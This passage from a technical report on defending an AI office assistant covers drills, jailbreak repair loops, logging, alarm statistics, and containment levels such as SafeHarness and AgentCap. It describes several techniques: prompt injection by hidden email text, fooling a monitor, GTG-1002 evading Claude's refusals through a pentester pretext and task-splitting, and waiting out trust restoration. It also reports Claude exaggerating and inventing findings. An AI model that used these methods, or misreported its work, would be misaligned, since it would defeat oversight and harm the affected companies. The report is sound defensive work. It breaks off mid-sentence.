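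The company shouldn't skip testing just because the new model is more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The company should also test the version that staff will use. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the deployed system.

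A third part of the programme is the *drill*, which tests the staff as well as the software. A drill for a poisoned file might go like this:

1. On a Friday evening, the drill leader puts a file with false bank details for an invented supplier into the shared folder, then sends a matching invoice. Any payment will go to an account the company owns. Only one manager knows.
2. The leader notes when somebody notices. If nobody has noticed after four hours, the leader raises the alarm, records a failure of detection and lets the drill continue.
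3. Staff suspend the assistant's payment rights and revoke its keys. The leader tries to make a payment with the old key.
4. Staff pay one urgent invoice by hand, to show that they can.
5. Staff work out which notes and payments the file affected, remove it, and return the assistant to a state saved before the file arrived.
6. The leader asks the assistant for the invented supplier's bank details. If the false ones come back, the restoration has failed.
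7. Staff rerun the tests and give back payment rights. The leader notes the time.

The drill measures the company's own detection and recovery times, and the company can fail it even when every component works. For example, staff might take six hours to restore normal approvals, against a limit of four, because only one person knows where the saved states are. No attack on the model would reveal this problem. The drill deliberately starts on a Friday, because one held on a Tuesday morning would not have exposed company A's unread weekend mailbox.

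Sun and colleagues propose a comparable sequence for AI developers, called *reset-and-recover*. When a system crosses a line that its safeguards were not designed for, the developer halts it, redefines what counts as safe, and builds a new verified checkpoint from the parts it still trusts. Redefining what counts as safe is easy to leave out of a drill. If the false invoice came from a real supplier's stolen mailbox, the company has to stop treating known senders as safe, or it will restore the assistant to a state open to the same attack.

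Drills also have limits. Staff who expect one are more alert than usual, and a company can rehearse only attacks that somebody has thought of. It helps to vary the scenario and the people on duty, and to keep the date secret.

### The repair loop

When an attack works, whether in a test or for real, the company or its supplier has to repair the defence. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how far a developer can get from very few examples. They started from the view that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so developers should get good at blocking new ones quickly. Their most successful method has five steps:

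1. *Collect an attack.* The developer finds a jailbreak that worked. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slow review could recognise a harmful answer after the user had received it, though not in time to stop it.
2. *Generate variants.* A language model describes the strategy behind the example, then writes similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
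3. *Retrain.* The developer trains a guard classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything.
4. *Check for lost usefulness.* The developer adjusts the blocking threshold to hold false refusals at their old level, then measures them on ordinary conversations.
5. *Deploy.* The new classifier replaces the old one, and the developer goes back to looking for attacks.

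Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies with three models. After the classifier had seen one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the strategies that the classifier had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. False refusals rose only slightly.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Text patterns that a language model wrote to match the examples also blocked familiar attacks well but did much worse on altered ones, as one would expect from Maiorano's results with paraphrases.

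This loop begins only after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it works better against harms that build up over many exchanges than against harm from a single answer. For the office assistant, losing $200 to a fraudulent payment is tolerable if it reveals a new attack, but leaking a customer file may not be.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find attacks on its browser agent before anyone uses them. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on a final version of each attack, this model could try it in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning. Outside attackers can't see this reasoning, so the company's own attacker should have an advantage.

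In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent on newly found attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and released the new model to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees attackers using a new technique, it can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

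OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to check any action it asks them to confirm.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single chip. It planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people reported.

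Sun and colleagues propose making repair a permanent part of the system. In their design, a fast model responds to users, a slower one checks and reasons about safety, and both face simulated attacks in what the paper calls a *safety wind tunnel*. The argument resembles a proof by induction. If the system starts within a safe margin and every update keeps it there, it stays safe after any number of updates.

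Developers can't yet verify a language model, and even if they could verify the first version, a faulty update would invalidate the result. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of opening a hole that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such hole within a year is $1 - 0.99^{52}$, or about 41%. Developers who make frequent repairs therefore need to test the system well after each change and be able to restore the previous version.

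### Whether repairs generalise, and whether they come in time

Peng and colleagues' results look hard to reconcile with those of Nasr and colleagues. Peng's classifier blocked most altered versions of each strategy after seeing a single example of it. Nasr and colleagues found that three defences that relied on training against known attacks failed almost completely, and so did most detectors trained in much the same way as Peng's classifier.

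The likely explanation is that *Rapid Response* tested the repair against altered attacks chosen in advance, such as ones that switched to a different code or added one more instruction, and no attacker probed the retrained classifier for gaps. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design around it. So there is good evidence that a repair works against close variants of the attack that prompted it, but little evidence that it holds against someone trying to get past it.

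Nasr and colleagues mention one kind of training with a better record. Image classifiers became meaningfully robust when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, though only to the kinds of attack they generated. OpenAI's loop for Atlas is closer to this than to training on a fixed collection of attacks, which is a reason to expect more from it, but there are no published success rates to confirm this.

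Repairs outside the model can generalise better. For example, a rule requiring a second approval for changed bank details works however the next email is worded, provided the approver checks with the supplier. After each successful attack, it is worth looking for such a rule before retraining anything.

Even a repair that doesn't generalise is useful if attackers need a long time to find the next route. Let $F$ be the average time from a repair to the next working attack, $D$ the detection time and $R$ the recovery time, including the repair. If attackers have one route at a time, the share of time during which the defence is open is

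$$\frac{D + R}{F + D + R}$$

Suppose attackers need 20 days to find a new way past the assistant's classifier, the company needs six days to notice, and the supplier needs four days to repair it. Attackers can then get past the classifier a third of the time. Halving the repair time reduces this to 29%, and halving the detection time reduces it to 26%. If automation cuts the attackers' search to one day while detection and repair still take six and four days, the figure rises to 91%. To get it below 10%, the company and its supplier would have to notice each attack and repair the classifier within about 2.7 hours in total.

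AISI's times of six and seven hours suggest that one day is realistic for a skilled team, at least against safeguards that anyone can probe. An attacker with several routes in reserve would do better than the formula implies, and one who uses a route sparingly makes $D$ longer. On these numbers, retraining alone probably can't stop a determined attacker from getting past the assistant's classifier. While a route is open, the payment cap still limits each loss to $200, but the number of losses depends on how soon somebody notices.

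## Monitoring for attacks while the system runs

Monitoring starts with software that records what the AI system does. Other software scores these records for signs of attack and alerts a person when a score is high enough. That person decides what to do. Monitoring fails if any of these steps fails, as it did at company A when nobody read the alert.

### What to record

Ordinary security logs record who logged in, which program ran and which addresses it contacted. For the Harlow email, those entries would look normal, because an employee with a valid login made a request and the mail program sent a message. A sentence in white text turned this into an attack, and an ordinary log doesn't keep the sentences that a program reads. The company therefore has to record more:

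| Record | In the Harlow case | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and everything else the model read | The employee's request, and the email with its white text | Where the instruction came from |
| Outputs | The model's summary of the invoice | What the human approver saw |
| Tool calls, with their arguments | A message to an outside address with ten invoices attached | What left the company |
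| Permissions used | The key for the mail program, and the rule that allowed the call | Which key to revoke and which rule to tighten |
| Model and data versions | The model's release number, and the dates of the memory and supplier list | Which other sessions the attack may have affected |

Megas and colleagues ask for much of this in their draft Cyber AI Profile. They also suggest logging an AI system's network traffic separately, so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI started a given activity.

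The software that runs the tools should write these records. If the model writes its own account of what it did, a hidden instruction can change that account too. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't have permission to edit or delete the records.

Even a careful log covers only part of an attack. A company that rents its model can see its own tool calls but not what other customers are sending. The supplier can see every customer's prompts, but it has no access to the company's bank account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how much a supplier can miss. A studio in China used Claude to write messages as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service,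 and no exchange showed the deception or how it made money. A better text classifier would probably not have helped much, because most of the evidence was in the apps and their advertising.

The log is also a copy of the company's confidential mail, so it needs at least as much protection as the mail. Anthropic says it found working credentials for a Russian government database among requests that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had quietly passed on to Claude. The person who typed them presumably didn't know that a US company could read them.

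### Using a catalogue of attacks

Security teams can use *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, to check whether their logs and alarms cover the attacks they are likely to face. It groups techniques for attacking AI systems under 16 tactics, or attackers' aims. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on.

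To use ATLAS, the company can take a possible attack, name the tactic behind each step, and ask which record would reveal it. Suppose the Harlow attacker also plants a note in the assistant's memory and gets a payment redirected:

| Step | ATLAS tactic | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Break into Harlow's mail account | Resource Development | None, because it happens on Harlow's computers |
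| Get white text in front of the model | Initial Access | The text the model read |
| Plant a note in the assistant's memory | Persistence | Changes to memory, if the company logs them |
| Forward invoices to an outside address | Exfiltration | Tool calls |
| Redirect a payment | Impact | Payments compared with the supplier list |

MITRE warns in its definition of Impact that a business process can look fine after an attacker has altered it. If an attacker redirects a payment, for example, the payment log would show an ordinary invoice, paid on time. Attackers also do some of their preparation on their own machines, where defenders can't log it.

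The catalogue is also useful after an attack. MITRE (2026) mapped behaviour seen around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for *chokepoints*, the techniques that attackers rely on. Chokepoints are good places for alarms because attackers have trouble avoiding them. Defenders can also test their alarms by simulating a technique. MITRE's first scripts for this simulate prompt injection against a company chatbot.

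According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and one project with industry added or revised more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A company that matched its alarms to the catalogue a year ago therefore probably has gaps in its coverage. Each technique has a maturity label to help defenders separate emerging threats from established ones.

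The number of ATT&CK techniques an alarm matches is a poor basis for ranking it. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted a category in ATT&CK, but the number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with Anthropic's risk score. The account holder with the maximum score, an espionage group called GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built software that let the AI carry out one technique after another with little human help, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

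The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one computer to others inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. (The score is Anthropic's own invention, and the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so attackers who stayed hidden may look different.)

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. This false-alarm rate is realistic because the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ refused the same share of live traffic.

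The detector raises 95 true alarms a day and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are malicious, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the developer needs more than 50 reviewers working eight hours a day. Each reviewer will see almost a hundred alarms a day, of which one or two will be real attacks. Megas and colleagues recommend human review partly to avoid "noise chasing" by automated defences, but at this rate the reviewers would spend almost all their time on false alarms.

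Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a detector caught all 100 attacks, only 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to one in 100,000 harmless exchanges.

In the earlier example, the office assistant's company received 200 malicious emails and 20,000 harmless requests a month. If the same detector worked equally well there, it would raise 190 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. That share is much higher only because attacks are more common there. A supplier's claim that "95% of alarms are real" therefore does not apply to a buyer whose traffic contains a different share of attacks.

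### Joining events by account

A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but several on one account can be strong evidence. Suppose an attacker sends 200 requests in a day to look for a way past the safeguards, and words them so carefully that the detector flags only 20% of them, or 40 requests. An ordinary user who sends 200 requests can expect $200 \times 0.0005 = 0.1$ flags.

To choose a threshold, assume that the 10 million exchanges come from 50,000 accounts with 200 each, and that false flags occur independently. The number of flags on an ordinary account then approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = 0.1$, and the chance of $k$ or more is

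$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

| Flags needed for an alarm | Ordinary accounts that reach it each day | Requests before the attacker reaches it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,758 | 5 |
| 2 | 234 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 25 |

With a threshold of five, the developer would catch the attacker after about 25 requests and wrongly accuse an ordinary account about once every nine months. The alarm is almost always correct, even though the detector misses four-fifths of this attacker's requests.

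UK AISI's automated jailbreak technique of February 2026 is hard to stop in any single exchange but triggers many flags while it searches for a working attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring across requests as well. By contrast, Megas and colleagues give the lowest priority in their tables to combining information from several sources when the aim is to secure an AI system, and add only that standard practices apply. That priority looks too low for a developer with many accounts.

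In practice, false flags don't occur independently. Someone who tests company networks for a living might send 200 requests about break-ins a day. If the detector flags 5% of them, the tester gets 10 flags and sets off the alarm every day. Anthropic runs a verification programme for such users, and Guru and colleagues say the company now routes riskier cyber requests through it if they could help either attackers or defenders. Verification reduces these alarms, but an attacker who takes over a verified account also gets its privileges.

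### How attackers avoid the count

The simplest way to evade a per-account count is to use more accounts. An attacker who spreads the 200 requests over 100 accounts sends only two from each, so no account can reach five flags.

Anthropic found one reseller of access to AI models that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Many customers of such resellers want to collect a model's answers to train their own models. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. In another campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000.

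A developer can respond by grouping events by a trait that is harder to replace than an account, such as a payment method, a network route or repeated wording. For example, Alibaba's requests all contained the same fixed prompt. If the 100 accounts share such a trait, their 40 flags can be counted together again. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity.

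However, broader groups catch more innocent people. Thousands of ordinary customers may share a network route, and several people may share even a single account. Anthropic investigated an account used for pox virus research and found that it was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

A stolen key causes the opposite problem, because the attacker's requests arrive under an honest customer's name. In one case from the same report, criminals used an AI key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Comparing an account's current activity with its past activity helps here. If somebody used the office assistant's key at 3 a.m. to write code for breaking into websites, the supplier could notice the change even if no single request looked alarming.

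Attackers can also probe slowly. Suppose an account sends one probing request a day among 199 ordinary ones. After 30 days it has about 9 flags and an ordinary account has about 3, but around 190 of the 50,000 ordinary accounts would have at least 9 by chance. After 90 days it has about 27 flags and an ordinary account has about 9, and probably no ordinary account would have as many as 27. A developer that deletes all its records after 30 days would have trouble finding this attacker.

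Customers have good reasons to want their prompts deleted quickly, and some have agreements under which the supplier keeps none of them. Anthropic lists abuse of these "zero data retention" agreements among the ways that state-linked researchers evaded its controls, and argues that suppliers need to retain some data to identify misuse. One compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep the date and score of each flag for longer. The supplier could then still find an attacker who works slowly over several months, but investigators could read only the last 30 days of text.

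### Monitors that attackers can fool

Ordinary code can check whether a payment goes to a listed supplier. Rules that detect a strange week of mail handling are much harder to write, so companies also use language models as monitors. These monitors read what the assistant read, so an attacker could also use the white text in the Harlow email to target the monitor, perhaps by claiming that the security team had approved the transfer.

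The company can make this harder by showing the monitor only the employee's request and the list of tool calls, without the body of the email. The monitor can still detect that the employee asked for a payment but the assistant forwarded ten invoices. Attackers may still be able to put text in the arguments of a tool call, so the company should also keep some fixed rules, such as an alarm for attachments sent to a new outside address. Adding a second language model would probably help less, because Yang's judges often missed the same harmful actions.

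Test results for a monitor deserve as much suspicion as those for any other defence. UK AISI reported in a case study that an evaluation of a monitor can be misleading because of the attack strategy the testers choose.

Some attackers now use automation to evade detectors. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it wasn't. This will most weaken alarms that rely on known wording or files. The attacker can reword an email as often as necessary but still has to send the stolen invoices to an outside address.

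### When to call a person

The company can't ask somebody to look at every odd event, so it has to decide in advance which ones justify an interruption. For the office assistant, the rules might be:

- If the assistant tries to pay an account that isn't on the supplier list, the software blocks the payment and phones the on-call engineer.
- If it sends attachments to a new outside address, the software holds the message and a reviewer looks at it within an hour.
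- If a session gets a slightly raised score, the software only adds it to the running count for that user and that sender.

Reviewers need to see the original email and the tool calls alongside the score, not just the model's summary. Megas and colleagues also want incident teams to set criteria for triaging reports about AI, and to decide beforehand when to roll back an AI component used for defence.

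Reviewers may read an alarm too late to prevent a loss. Anthropic reports that one group of criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If reviewers clear their queue once a day, an alarm goes unread for 12 hours on average. Software therefore has to take the first, easily reversible step, such as holding a payment, before anyone has read the alarm.

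If the developer bans an account seconds after a suspicious request, the attacker learns which request caused the ban and can avoid it next time. When the requests themselves do little harm, the developer may learn more by watching for a few days and then banning the whole group of accounts together. Waiting is rarely worth the risk if the assistant can send money.

### How Anthropic detected GTG-1002

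Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company found a serious attacker in its own traffic. The attacker, GTG-1002, got past Claude's refusals and used the model to break into other organisations' computers, not Anthropic's. Anthropic says the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

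The group got around the model's refusals in two ways. Its operators claimed to be testing clients' defences for legitimate security firms. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking a password. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so a classifier that judged one request at a time had little evidence of an attack.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed the group. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human operator could type. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly which signal led to the detection or how many requests came before it.

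During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Ten days is a long time compared with how long the attacks took. In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a network, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Even at the slowest of these speeds, attackers whose account stayed open for one more day could have done both twice. Banning accounts as they were found was therefore sensible, although it may have warned the group that it was being watched.

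Outside security researchers questioned the report soon after Anthropic published it. Many complained that it named no victims and contained no *indicators of compromise*, traces such as internet addresses and file names that other defenders could search for in their own logs. (Anthropic did publish such indicators for some of the cases in its September 2026 report.) Others doubted Anthropic's claim that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company estimated this share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

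Anthropic's report doesn't give the time of the first malicious request, so nobody outside the company can work out how long detection took, which is a more important figure for judging the monitoring.

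## Containing an attack and running in a reduced mode

Until staff or software detect signs of an attack, only the restrictions already in place limit the damage. Staff or software can then withdraw permissions, but this makes the AI system less useful.

### Limits that work before anyone notices

Even with the $200 per-payment cap, an attacker who controls the office assistant's model could take $10,000 in a few minutes by sending fifty payments, so the payment software also has to enforce the company's $2,000 limit on the total. If that limit reset every midnight, an attack that began on Friday evening and went unnoticed until Monday morning could use it four times. It is safer to reset the limit only after a person has checked the payments already made.

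Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key is useful. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that gives each of an agent's tools a signed token, which expires after ten minutes or 50 uses. Expiry does little against an attacker who works through the agent, because the agent gets new tokens in its next session.

Separate environments limit how far an attack spreads. If the sales and accounts departments each have their own copy of the assistant, with its own memory and keys, a note planted in the sales copy can't redirect a supplier payment.

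Some actions need human approval because nobody can undo them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last kind. Under this rule, an agent could move a file within the company without approval but would need approval to email it to a stranger.

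The company also needs a simpler way of working for when the assistant or one of its checks fails, and this fallback has to keep the same rules. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, made protective services fail, such as a scanner that checks files before an upload, and watched how agents built on seven models responded. In 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults, the agent lost the protection after the fault and went ahead anyway. Counting runs with random faults as well, 39 of 50 such agents still finished the task, so a user would probably have noticed nothing. (Faults were not the only cause. Agents worked without a required protection in a third of the runs with no fault at all.)

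Ma and colleagues saw no losses in 576 scheduled runs when software outside the agent enforced the protections, as expected if the enforcement works. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when the software also listed the missing conditions and how to meet them.

People also work around outages. If the assistant is down and a clerk pays an urgent invoice using the bank details printed on it, an attacker who caused the outage has got what he wanted. The manual procedure therefore needs its own copy of the supplier list, so that clerks can check bank details without the assistant.

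### Four levels of service for the office assistant

| Level | Security functions that remain | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | All six, each relying on its normal defences | Nothing |
| No outgoing payments | The payment rule holds even if an attacker controls the model, because the assistant has no bank key. The rest work as before, so a fooled assistant could still forward files. | Staff pay invoices by hand |
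| Read only | The assistant also can't send files out or plant notes in its memory. It could still show a file to the wrong employee or repeat false bank details. | Sending mail and updating files. Search and summaries still work. |
| Stopped | The assistant can't break any of the rules. Staff still have to protect the records, and the payment rule depends on the manual procedure. | Everything |

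The read-only level also has to cut outside connections, because an assistant that can open web pages can leak a file by putting the file's contents into the address it requests.

The model shouldn't set the level, because it may be under an attacker's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop controls that work outside an agent's reasoning and escalate in steps from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating and terminating it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) treats a kill switch as part of the environment around a running program, like the emergency-stop button on a factory machine. The simplest switch for the office assistant is revoking the bank key.

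### SafeHarness

The system that Lin and colleagues built, SafeHarness, changes levels automatically. It sorts tools into five tiers of increasing risk: reading, writing, running programs, using the network and destroying data. Then it works as follows:

1. Every three steps, it saves a snapshot of the agent's files and memory.
2. Before each tool call, it checks the agent's permissions and gives the call a risk score based on fixed rules. It allows calls with low scores and blocks those with high ones.
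3. A language model judges the calls in between. If it is uncertain, a second prompt asks whether the user or an injected instruction probably caused the call.
4. If the answer is an injected instruction, SafeHarness treats the attack as confirmed. It blocks the call, restores the latest snapshot and lowers permissions by one level. The first level removes destructive tools, the second network tools, the third the ability to run programs, and the fourth leaves only reading.
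5. After five safe actions in a row, it raises permissions by one level and relaxes its checks.

If the judge finds a call unsafe without confirming an attack, SafeHarness lowers permissions but doesn't restore the snapshot.

The default order of the levels wouldn't suit every company. If the office assistant's payment tool counted as a network tool, it would still be available after the first confirmed attack.

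Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks with safety risks. They ran each task without an attack and with five kinds: instructions planted in the task, in a tool's output, in tool descriptions or in a false conversation history, and a combination of these. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes and three agent designs, and compared SafeHarness with no defence and three simpler defences, one of which was just a safety policy in the model's instructions. These are the results for the mode without extended reasoning:

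| Agent design | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Safety policy | SafeHarness | Completed safely under attack: safety policy | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 67.5% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 20.2% | 62.3% | 59.4% |
| Agent that learns skills | 60.9% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |

Across both modes, SafeHarness cut attack success by about 42% relative to no defence, but at least a fifth of attacks still succeeded in every design. The far simpler safety policy led to slightly more safe completions than SafeHarness in the design with a critic. False conversation histories were especially hard to stop in the agent that learns skills, where 54% still succeeded, compared with 70% without a defence.

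The experiment provides little evidence about reduced operation, because Lin and colleagues didn't test lowering permissions separately from the other defences. The single agent could take at most five steps per task, and permissions return only after five safe actions, so their gradual return can hardly have affected that agent's results. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged tool calls inside SafeHarness and graded the results, so a mistake it made in both roles could go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tools were simulated and that no attacker adapted to the defence.

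### Six ways to interrupt an agent

Tallam's architecture has one component that decides what to do about an agent's proposed action, while ordinary network, identity, device and data controls carry out the decision. The component can choose among six interruptions as well as simply allowing the action:

| Interruption | What happens | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a question is settled or time runs out | Software rechecks an employee's authority before a large payment |
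| Escalate | A person or higher authority decides | The finance manager rules on a new supplier |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | While handling the Harlow invoice, it can open only Harlow's folder |
| Modify | Software rewrites the action before it takes effect | A reference replaces a customer's account number |
| Defer | The action goes ahead only if a condition is met by a deadline | A payment waits for the malware scan of its invoice |
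| Rollback | The agent returns to a checkpoint, and software reverses what it did since | Staff get the old file back, and the bank is asked to return a payment |

SafeHarness mainly responds by blocking, narrowing permissions and rolling back. It has no step for asking a person, the obvious response when its judge is uncertain about a payment. It also lowers permissions for the whole session, whereas Tallam's component can narrow them for a single tool call, so one suspicious invoice need not restrict other work. However, Tallam gives no schedule for restoring permissions.

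The two designs also mean different things by rollback. Tallam requires a reversing action for every outside effect and admits that some effects, such as a sent email, have none. SafeHarness restores only its own snapshots. Restoring an agent's own state is often not enough, even without an attacker. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed agent runs, and it classified only 35 as recoverable this way.

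Tallam's six interruptions are a better set of terms for designing the assistant's controls, but there is less evidence that the interruptions work. Tallam measured the speed and correctness of the component that makes the decisions, but has not yet tested the whole architecture on a live agent benchmark.

### Attackers who provoke false alarms

Any automatic restriction gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. Zhang and Xiong (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found texts of about 30 characters that made the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of user requests. They needed access to the classifier's internals to find these texts, and an attacker would also need a way to insert one into users' prompts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports attacks that make guard models for combined image and text input reject harmless content, with success rates of 78–84%.

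An attacker can also make a guard model too slow to answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Shield to Target*, using ten online shopping tasks and a 30-second limit for each check. When the software allowed any action whose check timed out, the agent submitted an unreviewed payment. When the software blocked those actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks rather than the usual five. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way, but the software need not respond to every timeout in the same way. If a check on the office assistant times out, the software could let it search for a file but require a person to approve a payment.

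The choice of trigger matters even more. Suppose every alarm takes away the assistant's payment rights until $W$ hours have passed without another alarm. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the share of time without payments is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda W}$$

In the earlier example, the company's detector raised 200 alarms a month, almost all for malicious emails. Attackers would therefore keep payments off 24% of the time with $W = 1$, and almost all the time with $W = 24$, even if they never fooled the model.

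The company should instead restrict the assistant only when it attempts something forbidden, such as paying an unlisted account. If hidden instructions fool the model once in a hundred attempts, that happens about twice a month, and payments are off only 6% of the time with $W = 24$. To keep payments off, an attacker would need to send roughly a hundred emails a day, which would be easy to notice.

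### Attackers who wait

An attacker can behave well until its permissions are restored and then resume the attack. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) calls this an *on-off attack*, in which a computer on a file-sharing network alternates between sending good and corrupted data. The recommended defence is to make trust fall faster than it rises.

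SafeHarness follows this rule, but its default settings are lenient. An attacker could try one hostile action after every five safe ones, losing a single level each time and then getting it back. SafeHarness also applies stricter checks when more than 30% of the last 20 actions break its rules, but hostile actions in this pattern never make up more than 20%.

*AgentCap* (2026) restores trust much more slowly than it removes it. It gives each agent a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. After a normal action the new score is $t + 0.01(1-t)$, and after an anomalous one it is $0.7t$. Three anomalies in a row therefore reduce the starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and is moved to an isolated environment after the third.

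Getting from 0.56 back to 0.8 takes 79 normal actions, compared with five to regain a level in SafeHarness. An attacker who tried something on every sixth action would end up in isolation by the fourth attempt. However, the office assistant handles over 900 requests on a working day, so an attacker could just wait less than an hour for honest employees to supply the 79 normal actions. Counting good behaviour separately for each sender would prevent this, although an attacker can use several senders.

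Slow restoration also can't prevent the first hostile action. *DynaTrust* (2026) raises trust slowly and lowers it sharply to deal with sleeper agents, which behave normally until something activates them. This delays such an agent from regaining influence after it is caught, but the agent has a clean record until then.

Lengthening $W$ forces a patient attacker to wait longer, but each alarm the attacker provokes then disrupts the service for longer too. The company can avoid part of this trade-off by setting different conditions for restoring each permission. Software could restore the right to update files after an hour without alarms, since staff can undo a bad edit, while payment rights return only after a person has found the cause of the alarm. If finding the cause takes four hours and this happens twice a month, payments are off about 1% of the time.

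### How sure to be before restricting the service

Suppose a restriction costs $c$ an hour in lost work and prevents losses of $h$ an hour if an attack is under way. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, the restriction is worthwhile when $ph > c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves a similar result for computer networks. In its model, an optimal policy is to act once the probability of an intrusion, given all the alerts so far, exceeds a threshold. Hammar and Stadler extend the approach to a series of defensive actions in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025).

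With invented figures for the office assistant, each step down has its own threshold:

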